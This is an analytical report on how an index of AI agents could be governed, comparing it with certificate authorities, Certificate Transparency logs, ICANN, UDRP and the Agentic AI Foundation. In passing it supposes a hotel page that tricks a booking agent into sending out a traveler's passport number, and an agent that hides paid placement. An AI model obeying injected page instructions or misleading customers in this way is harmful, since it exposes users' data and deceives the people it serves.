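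Entrust's answer in June did not satisfy Google. On June 27, citing six years of compliance failures and unkept promises, it announced that Chrome would stop accepting Entrust certificates issued after a cutoff date, eventually set at November 11. Chrome would still accept older certificates, so no existing site broke. Mozilla and Apple chose cutoffs later in November. Entrust began reselling another CA's certificates, and in January 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

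Google removed Entrust for rule violations that anyone could verify, since the certificates were in public logs and the deadlines were in writing. It didn't accuse Entrust of helping an attacker. The removal also caused little trouble for everyone else, because a site owner could buy a certificate from another CA the same day.

Browser makers have removed other CAs for worse failures. They dropped DigiNotar in 2011 after an intruder used its systems to issue a false certificate for google.com, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Symantec had so many customers that Google phased out its certificates over more than a year, ending in October 2018. The largest members of an agent index might also be the hardest to expel.

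It also helps a rule spread if those who ignore it risk being refused. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that HTTPS became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. They credit its later adoption to free certificates, browser warnings and a US order covering all federal websites. DNSSEC, which signs DNS records, dates from 2005. Browsers don't require it, and adoption is still below 10%.

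### Who could play the browser's part?

No single program like a browser handles all of an agent's dealings, but several kinds of company could still refuse an agent that broke an index's rules.

| Candidate | What it could refuse | Agents it couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Connections from their own assistants to unlisted agents, and access to their models | Agents on models that anyone can download |
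| Cloud platforms | Machines to run on | Agents on home computers or with less careful hosts |
| Payment networks | Payments | Agents that do harm without paying anyone |
| Large buyers | Contracts with the agent's operator | Agents that deal with other customers |

Model developers are the closest equivalent to browser makers because they often write the software that connects to other agents and tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could warn users before connecting to an unverified tool server.

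But a developer may prefer not to refuse anything. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits pass the command that starts a local server to the operating system without checking it. One proposed fix was for client programs to start only verified servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because MCP was designed on the assumption that a client's settings are trustworthy, and that the makers of client programs should add safeguards. Requiring verification would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a new file. Each new server makes such a rule harder to introduce, so an index meant to refuse unverified agents should start refusing them while it is small.

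A developer that acted as gatekeeper would be judging its competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its models that it gave Windsurf, a coding-software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Companies may choose their customers, but a developer that decided which agents its assistants could contact could block a rival's agent and cite safety. Google has a similar conflict of interest, since it runs both Chrome and a CA. The conflict does less damage there because outsiders can check whether a CA broke a rule more easily than they could check a claim that a rival's agent behaves badly.

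Cloud platforms can act fastest. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and the site was offline for about a month. But a cloud provider sees little of what its customers' agents say, so it would depend on complaints from others. A few large providers also host many agents, and a mistaken decision by one could put a small firm out of business.

Payment networks have better evidence, because banks tell them which charges customers dispute. Like ICANN, they also work through a chain of contracts, in their case from the network to banks and from banks to merchants. Visa took a step toward this role in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants recognize approved shopping agents. But rules against fraud could grow into rules about taste. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, both citing pressure from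 payment companies. Mastercard denied requiring limits on lawful games. The developers who lost sales couldn't easily find out who had made the decision, let alone appeal it.

A large buyer, such as a hospital group, gains the least power over others because an operator who dislikes its terms can sell to somebody else. For the same reason, its rules have little effect outside its own contracts, unless it is as big as the American government.

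No candidate enforcer covers every agent, and several working separately would be safer than one. With web certificates, browser makers already share the CA/Browser Forum's rules, but each decides alone whether to stop trusting a certificate authority. Competing companies that agreed to expel an operator together could also face antitrust claims.

### The line ICANN drew

Even with an enforcer, an index still has to decide what its rules should cover. Since 2016, ICANN's bylaws have barred it from regulating services that use domain names, such as the travel firm's agent at agent.example.com, or the content those services carry.

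The limit exists because nobody can easily leave the root. If ICANN could take away a name over what a website published, governments and copyright owners would constantly ask it to. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral.

Contract amendments that took effect in April 2024 do require action against "DNS abuse". The term covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (sending visitors to a false site, often by tampering with DNS) and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar with actionable evidence of such abuse must act promptly to stop or disrupt it. In July 2024 ICANN sent the operator of .top a breach notice over its handling of phishing reports.

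If a fraudster sets up an agent that poses as a bank's and collects passwords, that is phishing, and the registrar has to act. If a travel firm's booking agent picks a 35-minute connection or hides that a partner airline pays to be listed first, the customer may have a good complaint, but neither is DNS abuse. The case is harder if a hotel page tricks the agent into sending out a traveler's passport number. The traveler is harmed as she would be by phishing, but the travel firm is a victim too. Suspending the firm's domain, example.com, would take down its website and email, but the agent would keep running. A registrar could reasonably warn the firm without suspending the domain.

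Phishing usually leaves evidence that a stranger can assess in minutes, such as a copy of a bank's login page. A registrar ruling on the flight connection would need a standard for good service and records of what the customer had asked for. ICANN would then be regulating the service, which its bylaws forbid.

Moving the rules into one registry's contract doesn't fully avoid the problem. The bylaws let ICANN enforce a registry's commitments if they serve ICANN's mission. But in June 2024 its board decided that contracts for the next round of top-level domains would not include commitments that restrict content. A registry could promise ICANN that a known company is responsible for every agent, but ICANN might refuse to put in the contract a promise that no agent would give misleading answers. The registry could still adopt that rule itself, but it would have to enforce it without ICANN's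 help.

### Should an index go further?

ICANN's bylaws don't bind a private index, and there are good arguments for judging agents' conduct. Customers care more about what an agent does with a passport number than about who registered its name. An index can also recognize a pattern when twenty hotels complain of false bookings, while a single hotel with forty of them may suspect a software error. ICANN's own separation of names from conduct is also imperfect, because a registrar has to look at what a site does to identify phishing.

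An index can remove the booking agent's entry, but it can't refund a ticket or order the agent to change its instructions. Removal is too harsh a penalty for a bad connection. It is also too weak a penalty for theft, because clients may have stored the agent's address and could still reach it. The law on what an agent may say or sell varies by country, so a worldwide index would have to either apply one country's standard to everyone or keep many sets of rules. And if an index expels some agents for bad conduct, people may assume that it has examined the rest.

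If clients can easily switch to another index, an index can reasonably expel agents for something as minor as rude replies, because agent operators who disagree can list elsewhere. But when nearly every client uses one index, its rules govern agents much as law would, without a legislature or a court. A widely shared index therefore has good reason to copy ICANN's approach, with a short list of flagrant abuses that justify removal, and to leave other judgments of conduct to services that clients can replace.

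### Keeping names and scores apart

The web already has services of this kind. Google's Safe Browsing keeps a list of pages suspected of phishing or malware, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari warn visitors who try to open one. A flagged site keeps its domain name and certificate, and its owner can ask Google for a review. A browser maker could switch to another list without changing the domain name system. But because so many browsers rely on Google's list, a site flagged by mistake can still lose most of its visitors until Google corrects the error.

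The Agent Name Service divides the work similarly. A Registration Authority handles names, and competing Trust Index providers score agents. Drake's proposed registry also leaves conduct to others. In both designs, an agent with a low score keeps its name, and a client can ignore a scorer it distrusts.

MCP's official directory of tool servers is a working example. Under the permissive moderation policy published with its 2025 preview, the maintainers would remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but keep servers that were merely buggy or had security flaws. People could report a server, and other catalogs could copy the directory's data and add ratings or stricter rules. As of October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues describe the moderation as community-driven and report that the directory has put off scanning source code and countering poisoned tools until later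 versions.

Under that policy, the maintainers could have removed postmark-mcp as malware, but only after someone found the back door. Removal would also have left the package on npm, where existing users got their copies. A server with a known flaw that lets strangers read its users' files could stay listed. The policy is defensible for a list meant to be complete, if people's programs get their tools from a stricter catalog built on it. Programs that use the official list directly give their users little protection from bad conduct.

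Project NANDA would divide power over the index among federated registries and trust zones that set their own rules. A zone for hospitals might require clinical tests, while one for hobbyists might require only an email address. Clients could choose between zones, so strict conduct rules in one wouldn't bind everyone.

This arrangement is weak because nobody has the job of removing a bad registry. A registry that sold listings to fraudsters would survive as long as some clients consulted it. Other zones could stop accepting its credentials, but most people will never choose a registry, just as they never choose a list of CAs, so the makers of client software would probably choose for them. Those companies would then hold much the same power as the browser makers.

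### Thirteen bids for .agent

Another proposal would attach the rules to a top-level domain. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, argues for it in *Know your .agent!* (Dyson, 2026) and discloses at the start that she advises the group behind it.

Dyson calls ICANN "pretty laissez-faire" about registrants and thinks a registry should set the rules instead. In her plan, the registry for .agent would know its agents as banks have to know their customers, by tying each agent to a person or organization that can suffer consequences. She compares the registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes public companies disclose their finances and submit to audits. She also wants everyone who registers an agent to carry liability insurance, because she trusts an insurer, which has its own money at risk, more than a marketing firm.

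On enforcement, she mainly argues that companies that profit from agents shouldn't set the rules and monitor compliance. She would have outsiders do this, and they could enforce the terms of a registry's contract with ICANN.

The group applied for the .agent domain on August 12, 2026, according to *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026). Balázs Nemethi founded the Agent Community Foundation, the nonprofit that would direct the domain's policies. In the application, the group offers commitments that ICANN could include in the registry's contract. If ICANN accepts them and awards the domain, its compliance staff can enforce them, and the registry can't quietly drop them.

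Nemethi explains that each commitment has to be objective, measurable and mandatory for the registry. This favors rules about identity, because a compliance officer can check whether a registry confirmed a company's existence before activating its name, but would struggle to check whether the company's agent gave fair advice. The parts of the filing he summarizes concern who accepts responsibility for an agent. Similarly, Agent Community's *One-pager* (2026) rejects the idea that a domain name makes an agent safe, but it proposes a public signal of "good standing" under the community's rules, which an operator could presumably lose.

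On October 7, ICANN published a list with 13 applicants for .agent, more than for any other name in the round. They include OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company, Charleston Road Registry (CircleID, *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*, 2026). CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* adds an applicant that gives Alibaba Cloud's website as its own, and identifies the community applicant as Open Agent Registry. The number of .agent applicants may have fallen since, because by November 17 applicants across the round had switched 152 bids to replacement names and withdrawn nine (CircleID, *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*). The public can comment until March 16, 2027, and ICANN (2026) lists harm to a distinct community among the grounds for a formal objection.

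A community applicant can ask for priority over other applicants. According to Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle*, an independent panel awards up to 16 points, and the applicant needs 12 to get priority.

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An established community | 6 |
| A close link between the community and the name | 4 |
| Support from the community | 4 |
| Registration policies | 2 |

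An applicant could score nothing for its rules and still win priority with 14 points, because the process gives much more weight to proof that a community exists than to a good plan for governing agents. If the bid falls short and other applicants are still competing, ICANN holds an auction, which Dyson says her group couldn't afford to win.

Agent Community's *Why agents need names* warns that whoever controls the names can decide who gets one and what counts as verified, and that the rules will gradually come to favor the owner. The warning applies to Agent Community's own bid, since the applicant is a company. Agent Community concedes this and answers that what matters is whether anyone can take control away from the owner. ICANN can do that by ending its contract with the operator and moving the domain to another one. It is less clear what ordinary members could do. As of July 1, six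 weeks before the filing, Agent Community was still designing the governance structure. It reported 29,514 registered members, which is evidence of interest but doesn't show whether members could remove a director.

Even a well-run .agent domain could discipline only its own registrants, and a fraudster it rejected could buy a .com name the same day. The plan is modeled on .edu, which works as a signal because nearly every American university uses it, so people notice when a supposed university doesn't. There is no such convention for agents, and the travel firm has good reason to keep agent.example.com. Agent Community would let the holder of any domain meet the same standard of verification, which seems more useful than the suffix. A payment network could then require verification without requiring a particular suffix.

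### Eight seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, a new branch of the Linux Foundation, can already set rules that many agents follow. Anthropic gave it MCP in December 2025, and the Agent2Agent protocol joined in August 2026. Its top-tier (platinum) members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include model developers, the largest cloud platforms and a payments company, so they could carry out most of the refusals an index would need to enforce its rules.

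Bucknall and colleagues examined how the foundation makes decisions. Its charter allows at most eight platinum members, each of which appoints one person to the governing board. All the gold members, the next tier down, share one seat, and the two lowest tiers have none. During a three-year startup period, the members that contributed projects can veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the cap on platinum members. At the launch, the contributing members were Anthropic, Block and OpenAI.

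MCP has its own hierarchy. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say on the protocol, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. Below them are six core maintainers. All of them work for the eight platinum companies.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Can participants remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation's board | Eight companies appoint one person each; gold members share one seat | No route for the wider community |
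| MCP | Founders hold the lead role for life; others join by invitation | No |
| PyTorch, another Linux Foundation project | A lead maintainer with core maintainers | Yes, by a supermajority of core maintainers |
| IETF | Ten randomly chosen participants fill the main posts, mostly for two years | Yes; 20 participants can start a recall, which needs a three-quarters vote |

The comparison with PyTorch is more informative than the one with the IETF because, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, the IETF is unusual among standards bodies and has faced its own complaints about corporate influence. They found no platinum cap or startup veto in the PyTorch Foundation or the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, two other funds of the Linux Foundation, and both give lower tiers seats on the board.

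The same contrast is a reason for caution about the Agent Name Service. GoDaddy employees already form a majority of the project's steering committee. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the project, Ken Huang, who led the original research paper, praised the foundation's governance model as "vendor-neutral stewardship", but the foundation has no single model.

The chair of the Agentic AI Foundation's board, by contrast, said that the gold members' elected seat strengthened the foundation's commitment to "inclusive, community-driven governance". One can also argue that a fast-growing protocol needs a few people with a consistent plan, and that anyone who disagrees can copy the open code and start a rival. Bucknall and colleagues reply that none of these arrangements except the startup period has an end date. They also doubt that a rival could succeed, partly because many of the companies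 that might back one already support MCP. They don't claim that anyone has abused this power, and they accept that concentrated power might improve security, because a small group can impose an unpopular fix.

An index would make that tradeoff harder. If the eight companies agreed to have their software warn users about agents without a verified operator, the rule could reach many users within weeks, much faster than a new top-level domain could. A rule about conduct would let them judge agents that compete with their own, under a charter with no conflict-of-interest policy. Before taking on that role, the foundation could add seats for people who use agents but don't sell them, as the Cloud Native Computing Foundation does on one of its boards, and let an outside body hear appeals from expelled operators. If the startup period runs from the launch, its vetoes end in December 2028, when leaving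 MCP may be harder still.

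## Which domain-name and certificate practices work for agents with little change?

Whoever governs an agent index can copy four long-established practices from registries, certificate authorities (CAs) and browsers: public logs of certificates, names that each owner can subdivide, a procedure for disputes over names, and software that is secure by default.

### How a log exposes a false certificate

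After the DigiNotar break-in of 2011, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers reject a certificate that lacks signed evidence that a log has received it.

A log should be hard to falsify, even for the company that runs it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) therefore describes a design in which the operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. In the tree below, A is the hash of the first of seven certificates, and AB is the hash of A and B together.

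```
               ABCDEFG
              /       \
          ABCD         EFG
         /    \       /   \
       AB      CD    EF    G
      /  \    /  \  /  \
     A    B  C   D  E   F
```

Changing a certificate would change every hash above it, including the root. The operator regularly signs the current root, so it can't later deny having published that root.

If the travel firm's certificate is the fourth, the firm can check that the log contains it without downloading the other six. It computes D itself and requests C, AB and EFG from the log. It hashes C with D to get CD, AB with CD to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFG to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. In a log with a billion entries, it needs about 30 hashes, which fit in a kilobyte.

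A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the firm saved the root, ABCD, when the log had four certificates. It now asks for EFG and hashes ABCD and EFG together. If the result matches the new signed root, the first four certificates are unchanged.

Neither proof shows whether a domain's owner asked for a certificate. Finding that out requires a monitor, a program that downloads every new entry, rebuilds the tree to check the root, and searches for particular domain names. According to *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017), an owner who does this alone must continuously download the full logs, so many owners leave it to third-party services.

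On September 14, 2015, Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version that a CA sends to a log before it issues the real one. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the entry in the logs. Chrome had required logging for this type of certificate only since January of that year. Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates after searching the logs for a few minutes. Without the logs, outsiders would have had to rely on Symantec's incomplete count.

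But a log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare's monitor, which warns customers about such certificates, did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many to review. Outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

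Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates and calls their discovery lucky. Most DNS software accepts certificates that are in no log, so Fina, which issued these, could have left them out of the logs and software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

### A log for agents

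The Agent Name Service (ANS) already includes a log. If its Registration Authority (RA) wrongly registered agent.example.com for a stranger, the travel firm could find the entry and complain. The number of entries shouldn't be an obstacle, since a million agents with weekly releases would add about 143,000 a day, while CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day (Treitz, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*).

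The log would protect clients only if they refused agents that weren't in it, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. In ANS, clients look for a log entry only if they make the Gold-tier check. An impostor could stay out of the log and still deceive clients that skip that check.

Agents could improve on the web's method by supplying inclusion proofs, which show that a log contains an entry. Web logs typically have up to 24 hours to add a certificate, so a browser accepts the operator's signed promise to add it, which a dishonest operator can break. Browsers don't ask for inclusion proofs, partly because each request would show the log's operator which site a user was visiting. Instead, Google checks a sample of promises from Chrome users who have agreed to share them. Treitz modeled these arrangements formally and found that the basic system can identify who caused a false certificate only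 if the log is honest, but that auditing the promises removes that condition. An ANS agent can attach an inclusion proof to its description, so a client can check the proof without contacting the log. The draft makes this optional, but an index could require it.

The main weakness is that one company may run both an ANS registry and its log, whereas Chrome, Firefox and Safari require promises from at least two log operators. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that, without an independent check, someone who broke into such a company could forge registrations. They suggest publishing the log's root on a public ledger that the company doesn't control. This would expose later changes to the log and reveal whether the company had shown the travel firm one version and the firm's customers another. The company could still enter a false registration, so the firm would still need a monitor.

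Publishing every entry also helps attackers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that certificate logs reveal new services that may be open to attack. A public agent log would expose new agents in the same way, along with their version numbers. The draft allows companies to run a private ANS log to keep internal agents out of the public one.

### Harm that leaves no entry

Google could recognize the false google.com certificate at once because it knew which certificates it had ordered, but a stranger reading the same log could not have been sure. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains that anyone can prove cryptographically that a log's operator deleted an entry, but no such proof exists that a CA issued a certificate wrongly.

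Harmful conduct is even harder to detect. If the travel firm's booking agent starts sending passport numbers to a stranger, its log entry remains correct, because the firm did register the agent under the right name and perhaps the right version. The leak adds no entry, so a monitor that reads the whole log will miss it, and someone has to notice the leak and report it.

An index could log those reports too, so that it couldn't quietly delete complaints about an important member. But an inclusion proof would show only that someone made the complaint, and a competitor's false report would be just as permanent as a true one.

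Under ANS, the RA may not act on one outside monitor's report alone. Every finding must include cryptographic proof, and the RA must repeat the check itself. These rules work for a DNS record that points to the wrong server, because anyone can look up the record and compare it with the log. But a traveler whose passport number has reached a criminal may have only a suspicious email as evidence. For complaints like hers, an index needs an investigator who can ask for the agent's records.

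### Unique names without a central list

The registry for .com ensures that only one customer holds example.com. Only that customer can create names ending in example.com, such as agent.example.com, and it decides who may use them without asking the registry. Each name is therefore unique worldwide, even though no organization keeps a list of all of them.

The early internet kept its list of computer names and addresses in a single file that every connected computer had to copy. As the network grew, the file became too hard to maintain, and DNS replaced it in the 1980s. DNS now has hundreds of millions of registered domains, which is strong evidence that delegating control of names works at a large scale.

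Agent names based on domains get this benefit with almost no new infrastructure. Thousands of firms can each have an agent called "booking" because the rest of the name differs. An ANS name only adds a version number to the domain. NANDA's July 2026 draft uses names such as orders@moon-bakery.example, where the bakery chooses the part before the @. Domain-based names also inherit the weaknesses of the domains they depend on.

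### When someone else gets the domain

If the travel firm forgets to renew example.com and a fraudster buys it, he controls agent.example.com and every other agent name under the domain. He can then pass a CA's domain check and get a valid certificate. A person visiting the site might notice that it looks different, but a purchasing agent that has stored the name may send him the next passport number.

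ANS would catch this only at its highest tier, Gold, because the fraudster has a valid certificate and controls the domain's DNS records. A Gold client would detect that the new certificate doesn't match the log, but only until the fraudster registers the agent himself. The RA will accept his registration because he controls the domain, and it must then revoke the firm's registration. Any service that attaches a reputation to the domain must then start a new record, or the fraudster will inherit the firm's reputation.

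The RA might not learn of the change for months. It repeats the domain check only when the operator renews a registration or declares a new version, and the registration in the draft's example lasts seven months. A monitoring service also checks for changes in the registrant's details, but registrars redact many of those details.

A thief can cause the same trouble before the domain expires by breaking into the firm's registrar account. In January 2021 the editors of perl.com, a site about the Perl programming language, lost the domain for about a week after a thief moved it to another registrar. A registry lock, which requires manual confirmation before anyone transfers a domain or changes its name servers, makes such thefts harder.

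A fraudster can also register a domain that resembles the real one. Courtney and colleagues begin their draft with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent but finds a convincing fake with a valid certificate. ANS doesn't fully solve this problem, because the fraudster could register the fake agent under his own domain and pass all three Gold checks. The payment agent needs something that identifies the company it is supposed to pay, such as a company code in the original contract.

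A program that compares a stored name exactly will never mistake examp1e.com for example.com, as a tired person might. It loses this advantage if a language model picks the supplier from an email or a list because the name sounds right.

Most of the change that agents require is therefore on the client's side. When a company first approves a supplier, its purchasing agent should store the supplier's company code and current key along with the name. If the company code changes, or the key changes without a signature from the old key, the agent should ask a person before it pays.

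### Two months to settle a name

ICANN's Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), adopted in 1999, lets a trademark owner recover a domain without going to court. The owner has to prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name, and that the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith.

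The registrant has 20 days to respond to the complaint. A panel of one or three experts then normally has 14 days to decide. If the panel orders a transfer, the registrar waits ten business days to give the registrant time to go to court. A typical case takes about two months. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider of these panels, received just over 6,000 cases a year in 2023 and 2024. Trademark owners win most decided cases, partly because many registrants never respond.

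This procedure would work for many disputes over agents' names without change. If a stranger registers a domain containing the travel firm's trademark and runs a fake booking agent there, a panel can apply the same test it applies to websites. If the panel transfers the domain to the firm, the agent names under that domain transfer too. The firm can then register its own agent with ANS, which requires the RA to revoke the stranger's registration, so the firm doesn't need to win a second case in the index.

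NANDA's July 2026 draft tries to prevent such disputes.

| | Domain names and the UDRP | NANDA's July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a name | Usually whoever registers it first | Registries should hold a name until someone proves authority over it |
| Similar names | The trademark owner complains afterwards | Registries should detect names that look alike |
| Test in a dispute | Three things the trademark owner must prove | Not specified |
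| Time limits | Set at each stage | Not specified |
| Effect of a decision | Settles who holds the domain | Applies to one registry |

Raskar and colleagues also forbid registry staff from transferring a name based only on a brand claim or an unauthenticated support request. Anyone trying to recover a name should have evidence at least as strong as the current holder's. These rules are sensible, especially against thieves who pose as customers who need help.

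Proof of authority stops a stranger from claiming orders@moon-bakery.example, because he doesn't control the bakery's domain, but he can still buy moon-bakery-orders.example and prove that he controls it. A check for similar-looking letters may also miss that name, since nothing in it is misspelled. The bakery would then need a dispute procedure, which the draft recommends but doesn't describe. ANS also leaves dispute arbitration to future work. NANDA's registries don't share their records, so the bakery might also have to complain to each one separately. An index could avoid much of this by following UDRP decisions for names based on domains, but it would need its own procedure for other names, such as accounts on a platform.

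Neither system would help much in an emergency. During a UDRP case, the registrar prevents the registrant from transferring the domain, but the stranger's agent can keep running. At five actions a second, it could perform about 26 million actions in two months. ICANN's faster procedure for newer top-level domains, Uniform Rapid Suspension, handles only clear-cut cases and still takes about three weeks.

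The UDRP's test also doesn't address most harms. If the travel firm's own agent leaks passport numbers, a traveler who filed a complaint would lose, however serious the leak, because the firm owns the trademark and registered the domain in good faith. She needs someone who can stop the agent or cancel its access right away.

### Why encryption spread slowly

Neglected domains and unread logs cause less trouble if software defaults to the safe option, but the internet's history shows that such defaults are hard to add late.

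The web's original protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted. For years after HTTPS became a standard, websites used it mainly for payments, which the card industry required them to protect. Other site owners who wanted HTTPS had to buy and install a certificate, a task that Bucknall and colleagues note even experts could fail to complete. Those who went without it faced few direct consequences.

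Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and the US order for federal websites with making HTTPS common. All three changes came within a few years, so this history alone can't show how much each contributed.

IPv6, which provides many more network addresses, became a standard in 1998 but reaches only about half of internet users. It isn't compatible with the older system, so early adopters had to pay to run both. DNSSEC, which lets domain owners sign their records so that software can check them, has spread even less. Few owners sign their records and few people's software checks them, so neither owners nor software makers gain much from adopting it.

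Free tools exist for both IPv6 and DNSSEC, and the US government told its agencies to prepare for IPv6 in 2005 and to adopt DNSSEC in 2008. But browsers never warned ordinary users about sites that lacked either one. Three technologies are too few for proof, and IPv6 isn't mainly a security measure. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent index shouldn't rely on free tools and government orders alone. Programs that contact agents also need to warn about unverified agents or refuse to contact them.

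### How much should an index require at the start?

Changing a network is easier while it is small. On January 1, 1983, the managers of ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, turned off its original protocol, and every computer had to use TCP/IP. Nobody could force such a switch on today's internet. Agent systems may not stay small for long. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

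But early requirements can also be wrong. In March 2025, MCP gained an optional login system that relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register with a server when it first connects. Many server developers didn't know how to implement this safely. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite tested working servers with logins and found a flaw in this step on 96.6% of them. In November 2025, MCP's maintainers adopted a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.

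An index can also require too much of developers. In the 1980s, international standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP, and tried to specify everything before anyone had working software. European governments and companies such as IBM supported OSI, but it was so complex that different companies' versions were hard to connect. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their work by email over TCP/IP. Similarly, an index that required hardware attestation, regular audits and conduct scores from the first day could lose developers to one that required nothing.

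This history supports early requirements for things people already know how to check. An index can require proof that an operator controls its name, a log entry that clients verify, and an expiry date. Nobody yet knows how best to score an agent's conduct, so a mandatory score could become another outdated method that is hard to remove. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that tools, warnings and mandates can spread a security measure only after someone has defined it, and that many critical features are still undefined. They also don't claim to have shown that early design choices have already made MCP less secure.

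Expiry dates let an index correct its mistakes, because it could announce a new requirement and apply it whenever an operator renews a registration. Nobody could require encryption this way, because sites never had to renew permission to use HTTP. With seven-month registrations like the one in the ANS example, every listed agent would have to comply within seven months. Agents whose operators had gone out of business would drop out of the index, so customers who still relied on them would need a warning first.
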